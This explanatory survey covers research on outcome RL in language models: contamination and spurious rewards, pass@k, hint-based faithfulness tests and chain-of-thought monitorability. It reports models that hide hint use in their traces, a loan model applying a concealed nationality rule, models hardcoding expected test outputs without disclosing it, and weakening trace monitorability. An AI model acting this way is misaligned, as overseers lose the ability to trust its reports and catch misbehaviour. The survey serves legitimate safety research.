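The questions in popular mathematics benchmarks are on the internet, often with worked solutions. They may therefore be among the large amounts of text that a language model learns to predict during pretraining, the first stage of its training. Researchers call this test contamination. Contamination makes scores after outcome RL harder to interpret, because a model can score higher by reasoning better or by getting better at retrieving text from pretraining.

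In 2025 this led to a dispute about Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba that many researchers used for RL experiments. The model's benchmark scores rose even when the reward did not depend on the answer.

### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained this model with GRPO several times, each with a different reward. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, on which it scored 49.4% before this training.

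| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 points |
| One particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

For the third row, they kept only training problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. They suspect this helped because many wrong answers are close to the right one and come from mostly sound work. The coin toss result is harder to explain, because it rewarded half of all attempts regardless of what they contained.

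Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse with the random and wrong rewards. Qwen's gains from these rewards were also smaller on newer questions. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American competition, random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points, and rewards for correct answers raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, written after Qwen's training data ended, rewards other than those for correct answers produced changes of −0.4 to +4.5 points.

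Rewards assigned by coin toss can't directly favour correct answers, because correct answers make up about the same share of rewarded and penalised attempts. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how far one batch of attempts can move a token's probability.

Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. Once a token's probability has risen by more than that, clipping cancels further increases from attempts that won the toss, but attempts that lost still push it down. After a fall of more than 20%, clipping cancels further decreases from attempts that lost, but attempts that won still push it up. So on average, training pushes the probability back once it passes either limit. For a token that starts at 0.5, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token that starts at 0.85. Its upper limit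 would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so training resists only a fall. Over many updates, this makes the model drift towards text it already preferred.

When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, although scores in individual runs still rose or fell by chance. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they give clipping as their main explanation for the gains from random rewards and write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

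Other researchers doubt that clipping is enough to explain the gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, cites work arguing that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve, but it calls the question open. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that two OLMo-2 models changed by different amounts when trained on identical attempts with identical random rewards. It attributes the effect to the starting model's existing ability to use information in the prompt, which random updates may happen to reinforce.

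### Python that never runs

Before RL, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 already contained Python code. The model had no way of running the code, so it predicted the output itself. These responses were correct 61% of the time, compared with 28% for responses in words alone. After training on random rewards, about 95% of responses contained code. On average across the different rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems where the model had switched from words to code.

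To test whether the code was responsible, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model start every response with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any RL. The same sentence lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. The opening of the trace therefore had a large effect on both models' answers. Qwen's answers already depended on the trace before RL, and random rewards only made the more successful kind of trace more common.

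Code explains only part of the effect. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing Python, rewarding the format stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. Training on correct answers also followed a different course, with code becoming more common at first, then less common as the model got better at solving problems in words. This suggests that the model learned something from rewards for correct answers that it did not learn from random rewards.

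Part of the gain also comes from an artificially low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that, before RL, the model scored much higher without the official chat template, the standard text placed around a user's question. Most of the apparent gain from RL brought the model back to the level it could already reach without the template. Shao's group reports in a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that an irrelevant prompt raised the score by 19.4 points over the default one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better after RL should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no further training.

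### Finishing the question from memory

Wu and colleagues suspected that the random rewards were helping Qwen retrieve benchmark answers. They gave models the first 60% of each question and checked whether the continuation matched the rest of the question word for word, and whether it contained the right answer.

| Model | Benchmark | Questions completed exactly | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
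| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 1.0% |

In one example, given only the words "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", a related Qwen model supplied the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and solved it correctly. This is strong evidence that Qwen had been trained on many MATH-500 questions, since nothing in that opening points to 2²⁴. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the model, Qwen was no better than Llama at completing questions.

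Wu and colleagues then built a test that no model could have read. A program generated arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen on 700 expressions with five steps of calculation and, separately, on 700 with ten, and held back 300 of each for testing. The answers often had many decimal places, so an exact match would almost never have earned a reward. For a model answer *a* and a correct answer *b*, they used

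reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1)

with a tiny constant added to |*b*| to avoid dividing by zero. If the correct answer is 200, then 200.5 earns about 0.75 and 100 earns 0.25.

With this reward, Qwen improved steadily and ended above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave small gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding the less accurate answers made performance collapse.

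Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains from random rewards on MATH-500. The arithmetic test supports this less firmly than the completion test. If random rewards work by making Qwen write more code, they might also fail on long arithmetic, because code that never runs can't calculate the decimals. The arithmetic test also used a graded reward, unlike the all-or-nothing reward in the original experiment.

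Shao and colleagues report evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B does not simply recall answers. It stayed accurate on familiar benchmark questions when the numbers were changed, which it could not have done by repeating stored answers. It stopped using code when the questions were retold as a different story, so it may have memorised methods along with answers. A memorised method can still be functional reasoning, because the model has to carry it out on the new numbers.

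The harm from wrong rewards also depends on the subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, the Qwen models that kept improving at mathematics when most training answers were wrong also kept improving at science, but they did worse on graph puzzles once half the answers were wrong. Wrong rewards seem to do less harm in subjects where pretraining has already made the model strong.

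### Looking for recall inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the effect inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They used a copy that Shao's group had trained on misleading rewards. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before that training and right afterwards.

As training on wrong answers went on, the correct MATH-500 answers became more predictable to the model, while the full text of questions and answers became less predictable. In Llama and OLMo models, both became less predictable. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that training had let the model go directly from certain questions to stored answers.

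They located this route by undoing the training in some of the layers through which the model processes text. When they restored the main processing weights of layers 18 to 20 to their values before RL, accuracy on leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. Restoring the next two layers lowered it by only 6 points. On a set of questions from LiveMathBench, accuracy stayed at 70% throughout.

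These layers clearly contribute to the gains, but it's less clear that they retrieve memorised answers. A model can go from wrong to right by switching to code or fixing its format, so defining "leaked" questions this way assumes part of the conclusion. The untrained model got 78% of the leaked MATH-500 questions right in this test, although these were supposed to be questions it had failed. The same intervention had a larger effect on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, where accuracy fell from 88% to 72%. Yet Wu and colleagues found that Qwen could complete only 0.4% of Minerva questions when given the first 60% of the text, so there is little sign that it had memorised them.

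A more selective test gives a better estimate of how much recall matters. Yan and colleagues trained a detector to recognise leaked questions from the model's internal activity, and weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 whenever it fired. Among 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had learned to answer, the detector fired on 79, and weakening the neurons made 19 of the answers wrong. This supports a memory shortcut for only about 15% of the newly correct answers, though the method may miss some recall. Scores on newer benchmarks did not change because the detector almost never fired on them.

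### One attempt or a thousand

If even random rewards can bring out skills that a model already has, perhaps correct rewards mostly do the same. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the original model has a 99% chance of solving each one at least once, while the trained model's average chance is 50%. RL has made the model far more reliable overall but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

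In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models solved more problems than their starting models when given one attempt, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. The starting model could also solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that an RL-trained model could solve.

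With enough attempts, a model may also reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the traces for the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model had written at least one correct trace for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23. On AIME 2024, the starting model had done so for 5 of 6 problems, and the RL-trained model for 4.

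Wen and colleagues replied that lucky answers still distort the comparison. As described earlier, their RL-trained model kept its lead at up to 1,024 attempts on AIME 2024 and 2025 when both the answer and the trace had to be correct. The 2025 result is more convincing because the competition took place after the starting model's training data ended. The difference was small on MATH-500, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

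Their judge was an 8-billion-parameter language model, which checked each trace several times. The lead held even when every check had to approve the trace. But the judge required traces to be complete as well as accurate, so it may have rejected sound solutions that skipped steps, and an untrained model may write more of those. Lucky guesses also can't explain the programming results, because a guess almost never passes all the tests. However, Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, an RL-trained model that kept its lead in programming when many attempts were allowed.

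Wen and colleagues also found that the share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose from the first training updates. But after 180 steps, the model solved most of the easier training problems almost every time, and a substantial share of those correct answers still came from flawed reasoning. Outcome reward can then do little more to improve the reasoning on these problems, because groups of attempts that all succeed give GRPO no training signal.

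Later work supports both sides. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) had models attempt each AIME 2025 problem 256 times and grouped solutions with similar text. The table shows the average number of distinct solutions per problem for models with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Distinct correct solutions | Distinct wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.4 | 97.1 |
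| RL | 2.3 | 41.1 |
| SFT on a stronger model's traces | 14.4 | 67.2 |
| The same SFT, then RL | 7.0 | 16.5 |

RL removed many wrong solutions and some correct ones, which explains how a model can improve at pass@1 but fall behind at pass@k. SFT added correct solutions. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces beat its starting model at every number of attempts. The grouping of solutions relied on overlapping characters, though, so two wordings of one method could count as two solutions. The models also came from different developers, who used different training data.

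AceReason-Nemotron fits this account because its RL began from a model already trained on R1's traces, as Matsutani and colleagues note. Much of its broader ability may come from that earlier imitation.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the limit comes from standard RL training and that a curriculum, which controls the order of the training problems, can overcome it. Problems the model never solves give RL no successful traces to reinforce, and these are the problems that would require a new ability. The equation puzzles discussed earlier support using a curriculum, because Qwen did far better on hard puzzles after training on easier ones. The arithmetic experiment also counts against a strict limit, since Qwen beat the best of its 16 earlier attempts, but 16 is a small number in this debate.

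A model that solves a previously open mathematical problem can't have recalled the answer, but its success still doesn't show which of the steps it wrote helped it reach that answer.

### Planted answers

We can rarely tell from a benchmark whether a particular answer came from memory. To test this directly, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, fine-tuned a model to give a specific wrong answer to each of a set of multiple-choice questions it could previously answer correctly. Then they let it reason as usual. If it gave the wrong answer it had been trained on, it had probably relied on memory over reasoning. If its trace also argued for that answer, they counted the trace as a fabricated justification, which is the third kind of memorisation described at the start.

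Such justifications were clearly more common in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained by SFT on its traces) than in the models Wang and colleagues classify as RL-trained. They were also less common in larger models. Planted answers of any kind succeeded less often in mathematics and logic than in other subjects.

The two groups differ in their base models as well as their training method. The distilled models are built on Llama and Qwen2.5, while the others are Qwen3 and Phi-4 models. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller experiment by training one distilled Llama model further on about 1,350 mathematics and logic questions. They then planted one wrong answer in its memory and inserted a sentence recommending a different wrong answer into its trace.

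| Further training | Gave the planted answer | Gave the answer suggested in the trace | Accuracy without interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 37.8% | 72.5% |
| SFT on answers alone | 31.1% | 39.2% | 78.7% |
| Outcome RL | 26.2% | 25.9% | 86.9% |
| Outcome RL with forgetting | 23.4% | 19.7% | 89.1% |

RL made the model less likely to use the planted memory, which is evidence against the idea that RL mainly rewards recall. But the model also became less responsive to the sentence inserted in its trace. Wang and colleagues interpret this as greater confidence in its earlier reasoning, but it could also mean that the answer depends less on the text in general. Distinguishing these explanations would require changing the model's own steps. The model in the SFT row was trained on answers without traces, so comparing it with the RL model isn't a direct comparison between distillation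 and RL.

Wang and colleagues point out that an outcome reward is the same whether the model recalled the answer or worked it out. They therefore alternated RL with training that made the model forget memorised answers (last row). Accuracy on subjects outside the training data rose to 75.7%, compared with 74.5% for ordinary RL and 71.6% before either kind of training. The 1.2-point gain over ordinary RL is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if ordinary RL had partly rewarded recall instead of reasoning.

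## Hinted questions: whether the reasoning reports what moved the answer

Wang and colleagues planted wrong answers in a model's memory. Other researchers plant an answer in the question itself as a hint, which gives them more control because they can ask the same question with and without the hint. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful trace should mention the hint.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When they trained a model with outcome RL, it mentioned hints more often at first, but the improvement then levelled off.

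### The test

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)."
3. Keep the question only if the answer changes to A.
4. Have a judge, usually another language model, decide whether the trace mentions the hint and relies on it.

If hints change the answers to 200 questions and the reasoning traces for 50 of them mention the hint, the mention rate is 25%. Chen and colleagues also adjust for answers that would have changed to the hinted answer by chance.

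The six kinds of hint were an opinion about the answer, an earlier answer attributed to the model, a black square marking the right option in a series of examples, a data tag containing the answer, leaked grading code, and a message about unauthorised access to the system.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

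### Early gains from outcome RL

Outcome reward does not directly reinforce mentioning a hint unless the mention makes success more likely. Mentions could still become more common as a side effect of learning to reason more carefully, but there is no reason to expect the increase to continue until every trace is faithful.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, measured a similar levelling-off in two small models that had already been trained to imitate long reasoning traces. They trained these models with GRPO for 800 updates, rewarding only correct answers and correct formatting. During training, a second language model read the traces and judged whether a hint had influenced each answer. The score is the share of influenced answers it correctly identified multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identified, so shares of 80% and 75% would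 give a score of 0.60.

| Training problems | Gain in first 300 updates | Further gain by update 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures use the best score from the first 300 updates, so noise inflates them somewhat. Even so, most of the improvement came early with every type of problem, and it had no consistent relation to how well the models performed. Training on instructions alone made the smaller model's traces much easier to monitor, but its performance on other tasks fell.

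Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the models settling on a narrower range of responses, which are easier to read. They also examined attention, the weight a network gives to one part of the text while processing another. The score rose as the models gave more weight to the question while processing the trace and the answer, and it tended to fall as they gave more weight to the trace while processing the answer. A model might therefore report hints more often because it gives more weight to the question, without relying more on its reasoning.

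However, attention is only a rough guide to what a network uses, and a more direct test gave more support to the dependence hypothesis. The researchers changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed with it. In the larger model, checkpoints that did well on the hint test usually did well on this one too, but the two tests agreed less consistently in the smaller model.

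### When a shortcut earns the reward

Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where using a hint earned reward. The models learned to use the hints, but their traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Young takes this to suggest that outcome RL actively separates what a model does from what it writes. But the rate could stay low without any active separation, since the model earns the same reward whether or not it mentions the hint.

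A small experiment in *Do models say what they learn?* shows what such traces can look like. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a loan officer. They prompted it to judge whether applicants would repay, but rewarded it for following a hidden rule, which was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The model had learned the rule after about 150 updates, and it followed the rule on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications.

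The model's traces never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of them, barely more than before training, and usually only in a summary of the application. But the model judged the same finances differently depending on the applicant's nationality. One pair of applications described a 65-year-old man who spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The model called the gap a minor concern and expected him to repay when he was Canadian, but saw a relatively high risk of default when he was American.

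The researchers then took 1,200 traces that didn't mention nationality, kept the text fixed and switched the nationality in the application. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so nationality affected the decision mostly by changing what the model wrote. This fits the dependence hypothesis, although the trace in the printed example ends by stating whether the applicant is likely to repay, so the recommendation may be little more than a copy of that statement. The trace is functional, since it leads to the rewarded decision, but it is unfaithful because it omits nationality's influence.

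The researchers also tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and whether income exceeded expenses. Before training, they measured whether traces that used the relevant attribute tended to reach the rewarded answer. RL usually made such traces more common if they did, and it made them rarer if they tended to reach the wrong answer. The theory of outcome reward set out earlier predicts this pattern. But the changes were small, and RL cannot reinforce citing nationality in a model that never does so.

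These results come from one chat model, and its developers had probably trained it not to justify decisions by nationality. A model without that training might have stated the rule. The rule also takes no calculation, so the model could apply it without writing it down.

### Newer models and different judges

Chen and colleagues' rates depend heavily on the method used to judge the traces. Young ran a similar test on 12 open models, using more explicit hints, and found mention rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. For hints that cited a professor, a method that first searched for key phrases counted 97.3% of traces as faithful. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether each trace relied on the hint, counted only 53.9% of the same traces as faithful.

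In 2026, an automated research system at Redwood Research, directed by a human researcher, repeated the original test on 30 models. It couldn't reproduce the DeepSeek-R1 results either. R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had found, and the reason is unclear. R1's traces looked much more faithful than in the original study when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but the faithfulness rate came close to the original 39% when the judge was Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024.

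The level at which a mention rate settles during RL therefore means little unless the reader knows which judge scored the traces. The shape of the curve is more reliable if the same judge scores every checkpoint, though training could still change the style of the traces in ways that affect the judge's scores.

Anthropic had written in some model reports that newer Claude models used such hints so rarely that the test no longer worked. Redwood Research found that every Claude model it tested still followed them, though less often than the older models. OpenAI's GPT-5 mentioned hints fairly often, while its GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them. For these and many other recent models, the judge saw only a summary of the trace, which may have left out a mention of the hint.

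All 30 models mentioned hints more often when the hint was wrong, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Part of this difference comes from a flaw in the test, which counts a correct hint only if the model first got the question wrong. The model may get it right on a second try without the hint. After removing questions that the models sometimes solved unaided, the difference was still 19 points. A correct hint can also lead a model to a sound argument that then seems to need no hint, whereas a wrong answer is harder to justify without mentioning its source.

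Young argues that training method and model family predict faithfulness better than size does. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of outcome RL, because all 12 models had gone through some form of RL and also differ in data and design.

### One model at four stages

Comparing saved copies of one model shows more clearly what each training stage does. In a 2026 blog post, Dhoot tested OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage. The stages are pretraining, SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and finally outcome RL. DPO shows the model pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely.

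Dhoot chose 100 questions that the pretrained model could often answer correctly, added a data tag with a wrong answer, and ran each question 20 times at every stage.

| Stage | How often it followed the hint | How often it then hid the influence |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | about 10% | highest of the four |
| After SFT | nearly twice as often | 43% |
| After DPO | slightly less than after SFT | over 50% |
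| After outcome RL | lowest of the four | about the same as after DPO |

The pretrained model's high rate of hiding mostly reflects poor formatting. Many of its traces repeated the question for pages, and some were empty or came after the answer.

After SFT, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that the planted answer in the tag was different, and then gave the planted answer anyway. After DPO, it stopped noting the conflict. It would drop a minus sign or change a constant so that its calculation reached the planted answer, or reinterpret the question to make that answer correct. After outcome RL, it followed the hint less often. When it did follow the hint, it tended to cite another part of the data, such as the question's listed success rate, instead of the planted answer.

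In this model, preference training did the most to make the traces less open, and outcome RL didn't change how open they were. Undisclosed hint-following still became rarer after DPO because the model followed fewer hints. By these figures, it fell from about 8% of all attempts after SFT to perhaps 5% after outcome RL.

Dhoot also compared each copy of the model with and without its reasoning. Writing a trace reduced unfaithful behaviour by 11 points after SFT and 13 points after outcome RL, but made no clear difference after DPO, when the model often used its reasoning to justify the hint. Each stage used different data, so we can't tell from this comparison whether DPO itself or its training examples caused the change.

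### Hints that need calculation

The tag in the OLMo-3 study states the answer outright, so a model can use it without writing anything. In an earlier post, Dhoot gave 11 models hints that they had to work out. One hint numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the correct answer as the letter numbered (X + D) mod 4. With X = 23 and D = 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is C according to the hint.

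The models rarely followed these hints, and when they did, they wrote out the calculation. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* describes a larger test with difficult mathematics problems and a prompt that strongly encouraged models to use the hints. In 21,272 traces where the hint was too complex to use without writing out the steps, METR found only three in which the model may have left out both the hint and the steps.

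This resembles the difference between the matrix and geometry puzzles, where the trace mattered more when the model had to write down intermediate results. But models also write things down when they don't need to. Dhoot also asked models to decode several kinds of hint without a trace. Some models did this easily, yet they hid their use of such hints in fewer than 30% of cases. Different training could remove this habit of writing down more than they need to.

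### Making the answer pass through the trace

If outcome reward doesn't care which route leads to the answer, developers could change how the model learns from the reward. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, tried this. They treat reasoning as a path from the prompt *P* to the trace *C* to the answer *A*, and require three properties:

- **Sufficiency:** the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so H(*A* | *C*) is low.
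- **Completeness:** once we know the trace, the prompt tells us almost nothing more about the answer, so I(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

Suppose the prompt contains the hint "42", and the model calculates 37 in its trace but answers 42. The trace is incomplete because we need the prompt to explain the answer. Necessity is close to the causal importance that Yu and colleagues measured.

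To estimate completeness and necessity, Jia and colleagues calculate how much a tiny change in each token would affect the answer. If prompt tokens account for 20% of the total effect and trace tokens for 70%, the answer depends more on the trace. These estimates correctly ranked two models by how openly they reported hints, but a test on only two models is weak evidence.

Their training methods keep the usual attempts and rewards and change only the update. One method hides the prompt from the answer tokens during the update. Another, which they call CoT Gradient, still takes the error signal from the answer but updates the weights only through the network's processing of the trace.

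They first trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary outcome RL, accuracy settled near 75%, the score a model would get by copying the hint, and the traces seldom contained the hinted number. The researchers then changed that number either in the prompt or in the trace. As ordinary training went on, changes to the prompt affected the answer more and changes to the trace affected it less, as the bypass hypothesis predicts. This shift did not occur with CoT Gradient, and the model was also right more often when the hint was wrong.

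The new methods made the hinted number appear in far more traces, but this is weaker evidence of openness about using the hint, because when the hint is right, a trace that works out the answer without it will contain the same number.

The second task was to repair faulty programs. The reward depended on tests that the model could see, so it could cheat by storing the expected outputs in a table. All the models learned to do this, whichever method trained them. Ordinary RL almost never produced traces that revealed the plan, while CoT Gradient and two of the other three methods did so much more often.

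In the third experiment, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints and added wrong hints only at test time. The models trained with CoT Gradient and with ordinary RL had similar accuracy and followed the hints about equally often. But the model became less likely to explicitly acknowledge the hints it followed under ordinary RL, while that rate held steady under CoT Gradient.

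Ordinary RL therefore didn't produce the early gains here that it did in the other studies. This may be because the models that Xiong and colleagues trained had already learned to write long traces, while this one started as an ordinary chat model. Either way, developers can't count on outcome reward to make a model more open early in training.

### Leaving out the hint but using the reasoning

A trace can omit a hint and still affect the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. No short text can list everything that influenced a network, so a missing hint doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is unfaithful.

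They test this by separating two routes from the hint to the answer. Let *p* be the probability of the hinted option:

direct effect = *p*(hinted question, original trace) − *p*(original question, original trace)
indirect effect = *p*(original question, hinted trace) − *p*(original question, original trace)

The "hinted trace" is what the model writes after seeing the hint, and the experiment includes only hinted traces that never mention it. Suppose the hinted option has a 10% probability when the model sees no hint and uses the trace it wrote without one. If adding the hint but keeping that trace raises the probability to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If leaving out the hint but using the hinted trace raises it from 10% to 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points, which means the hint influences the answer through the trace.

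When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. When a data tag gave the answer, the direct effect usually dominated. With the tag, a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, had a negative indirect effect, meaning that its trace made the hinted answer less likely.

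This is a good reason not to treat every unmentioned hint as evidence for the bypass hypothesis. The loan model is another, since its decisions mostly followed its traces. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that this kind of influence may cause some harmful behaviour but can't support complex scheming.

Zaman and Srivastava also had models answer each question many times and checked whether any trace mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, one Gemma model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for nearly 90% of questions. They take this as a sign that the model often leaves the hint out for brevity. But if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would still produce at least one mention 89% of the time, and someone who read a single trace would usually see no mention of it.

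The answer's dependence on the text doesn't help such a reader either. The loan model's traces would probably do well on sufficiency, completeness and necessity, because the slanted assessment of the applicant's finances contains nearly everything needed to predict the decision. Each trace also looks reasonable by itself. A reader can see the bias only by comparing the traces for two applicants who differ in nationality and nothing else.

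## Frontier models: how much they still need written reasoning

Most of the experiments so far used small models, which often need to write out intermediate steps to get a calculation or puzzle right. A stronger model can do more of that work internally, so its trace may be optional, in which case outcome RL would do less to keep the trace tied to the answer.

This matters to developers because they read traces to catch misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor, often another language model, can catch a system doing something it shouldn't. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based on the institute's tests of models before release.

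### Doing the task without a trace

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two stand-ins for monitorability. The first is how hard a task a model can do without written reasoning. Testers measure this by giving the model increasingly hard problems and making it answer immediately. Researchers often express the result as a time horizon, which is the time a person would need for the hardest tasks the model can usually do. If a model without written reasoning can solve problems that take a person two minutes but fails at those that take ten, its horizon is between two and ten minutes.

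Suppose its successor can also solve ten-minute problems without a written trace. On a five-minute problem, the older model probably had to write down some of its work, where a reader could see it. The newer model may still write a trace, but it doesn't need one to reach the answer, so the text may have played no part.

The dirty-apple example shows how this could weaken outcome RL. The robot's success rates after the true and the false sentence differed by 0.8, which gave a gradient of 0.2 towards the true one. A stronger model might see the dirt for itself and go to the sink 95% of the time after the true sentence and 85% after the false one. The gradient would then be 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, an eighth as large. Training would correct the text much more slowly, even though the robot would usually succeed.

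OpenAI found that reasoning without a trace improves with the quality of the base model, which is the model as it stands after pretraining. The measure of quality was perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p(next token))

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every actual next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives each a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. One plausible reason for the link is that ordinary text often leaves out the working. If a web page prints "408" right after "17 × 24 =", a model can predict those digits reliably only by multiplying internally or by having memorised the product.

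draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence for the same pattern. Base models with lower perplexity tend to become finished models that can do more without a trace, and the correlation is strong. A correlation between models leaves room for other causes, since developers usually improve the data, the size and the later training together. A base model that has read more of the test problems would also do better on both measures.

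Some changes in architecture have the same effect, and draganover's example is the looped transformer. An ordinary transformer passes each token once through a fixed stack of layers, while a looped one sends it through some layers several times, so the model can take more sequential steps before it writes anything. In the chain-following task described earlier, the fixed number of layers stopped the model from skipping the trace. Looping would let it follow longer chains internally.

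OpenAI's findings about RL concern the second measure, how far a model can shape its trace on request. RL and training on model-generated data can increase this ability, although OpenAI had earlier found, in March 2026, that it fell with more post-training. So the evidence that stronger base models need their traces less does not show that RL reduces the need. RL also does not always make monitoring harder, since it made traces easier to monitor at first in the small models that Xiong and colleagues trained.

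OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces. The first measure is imperfect partly because a model that can skip a step may still write it down, as some models did in Dhoot's hint tests.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and disclosed that its reasoning was harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card's description of "a substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths, even when the monitor had the full context. Since the gap appears between outputs of similar length, shorter outputs can't fully explain it.

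OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes an outside test by AISI, which found that Astra was much better than earlier GPT models at doing mathematics without written reasoning. AISI cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result.

OpenAI has attributed the fall in monitorability to greater capability, not to architecture or direct training pressure on the traces. draganover cites reports that Astra is a looped transformer, so architecture may also have contributed. Comparing two released models can't settle this, since they differ in pretraining, architecture and RL at once. Settling it would require versions of a model that differ in only one of these.

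In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which the model is told to evade monitoring. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also saw no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that require less reasoning.

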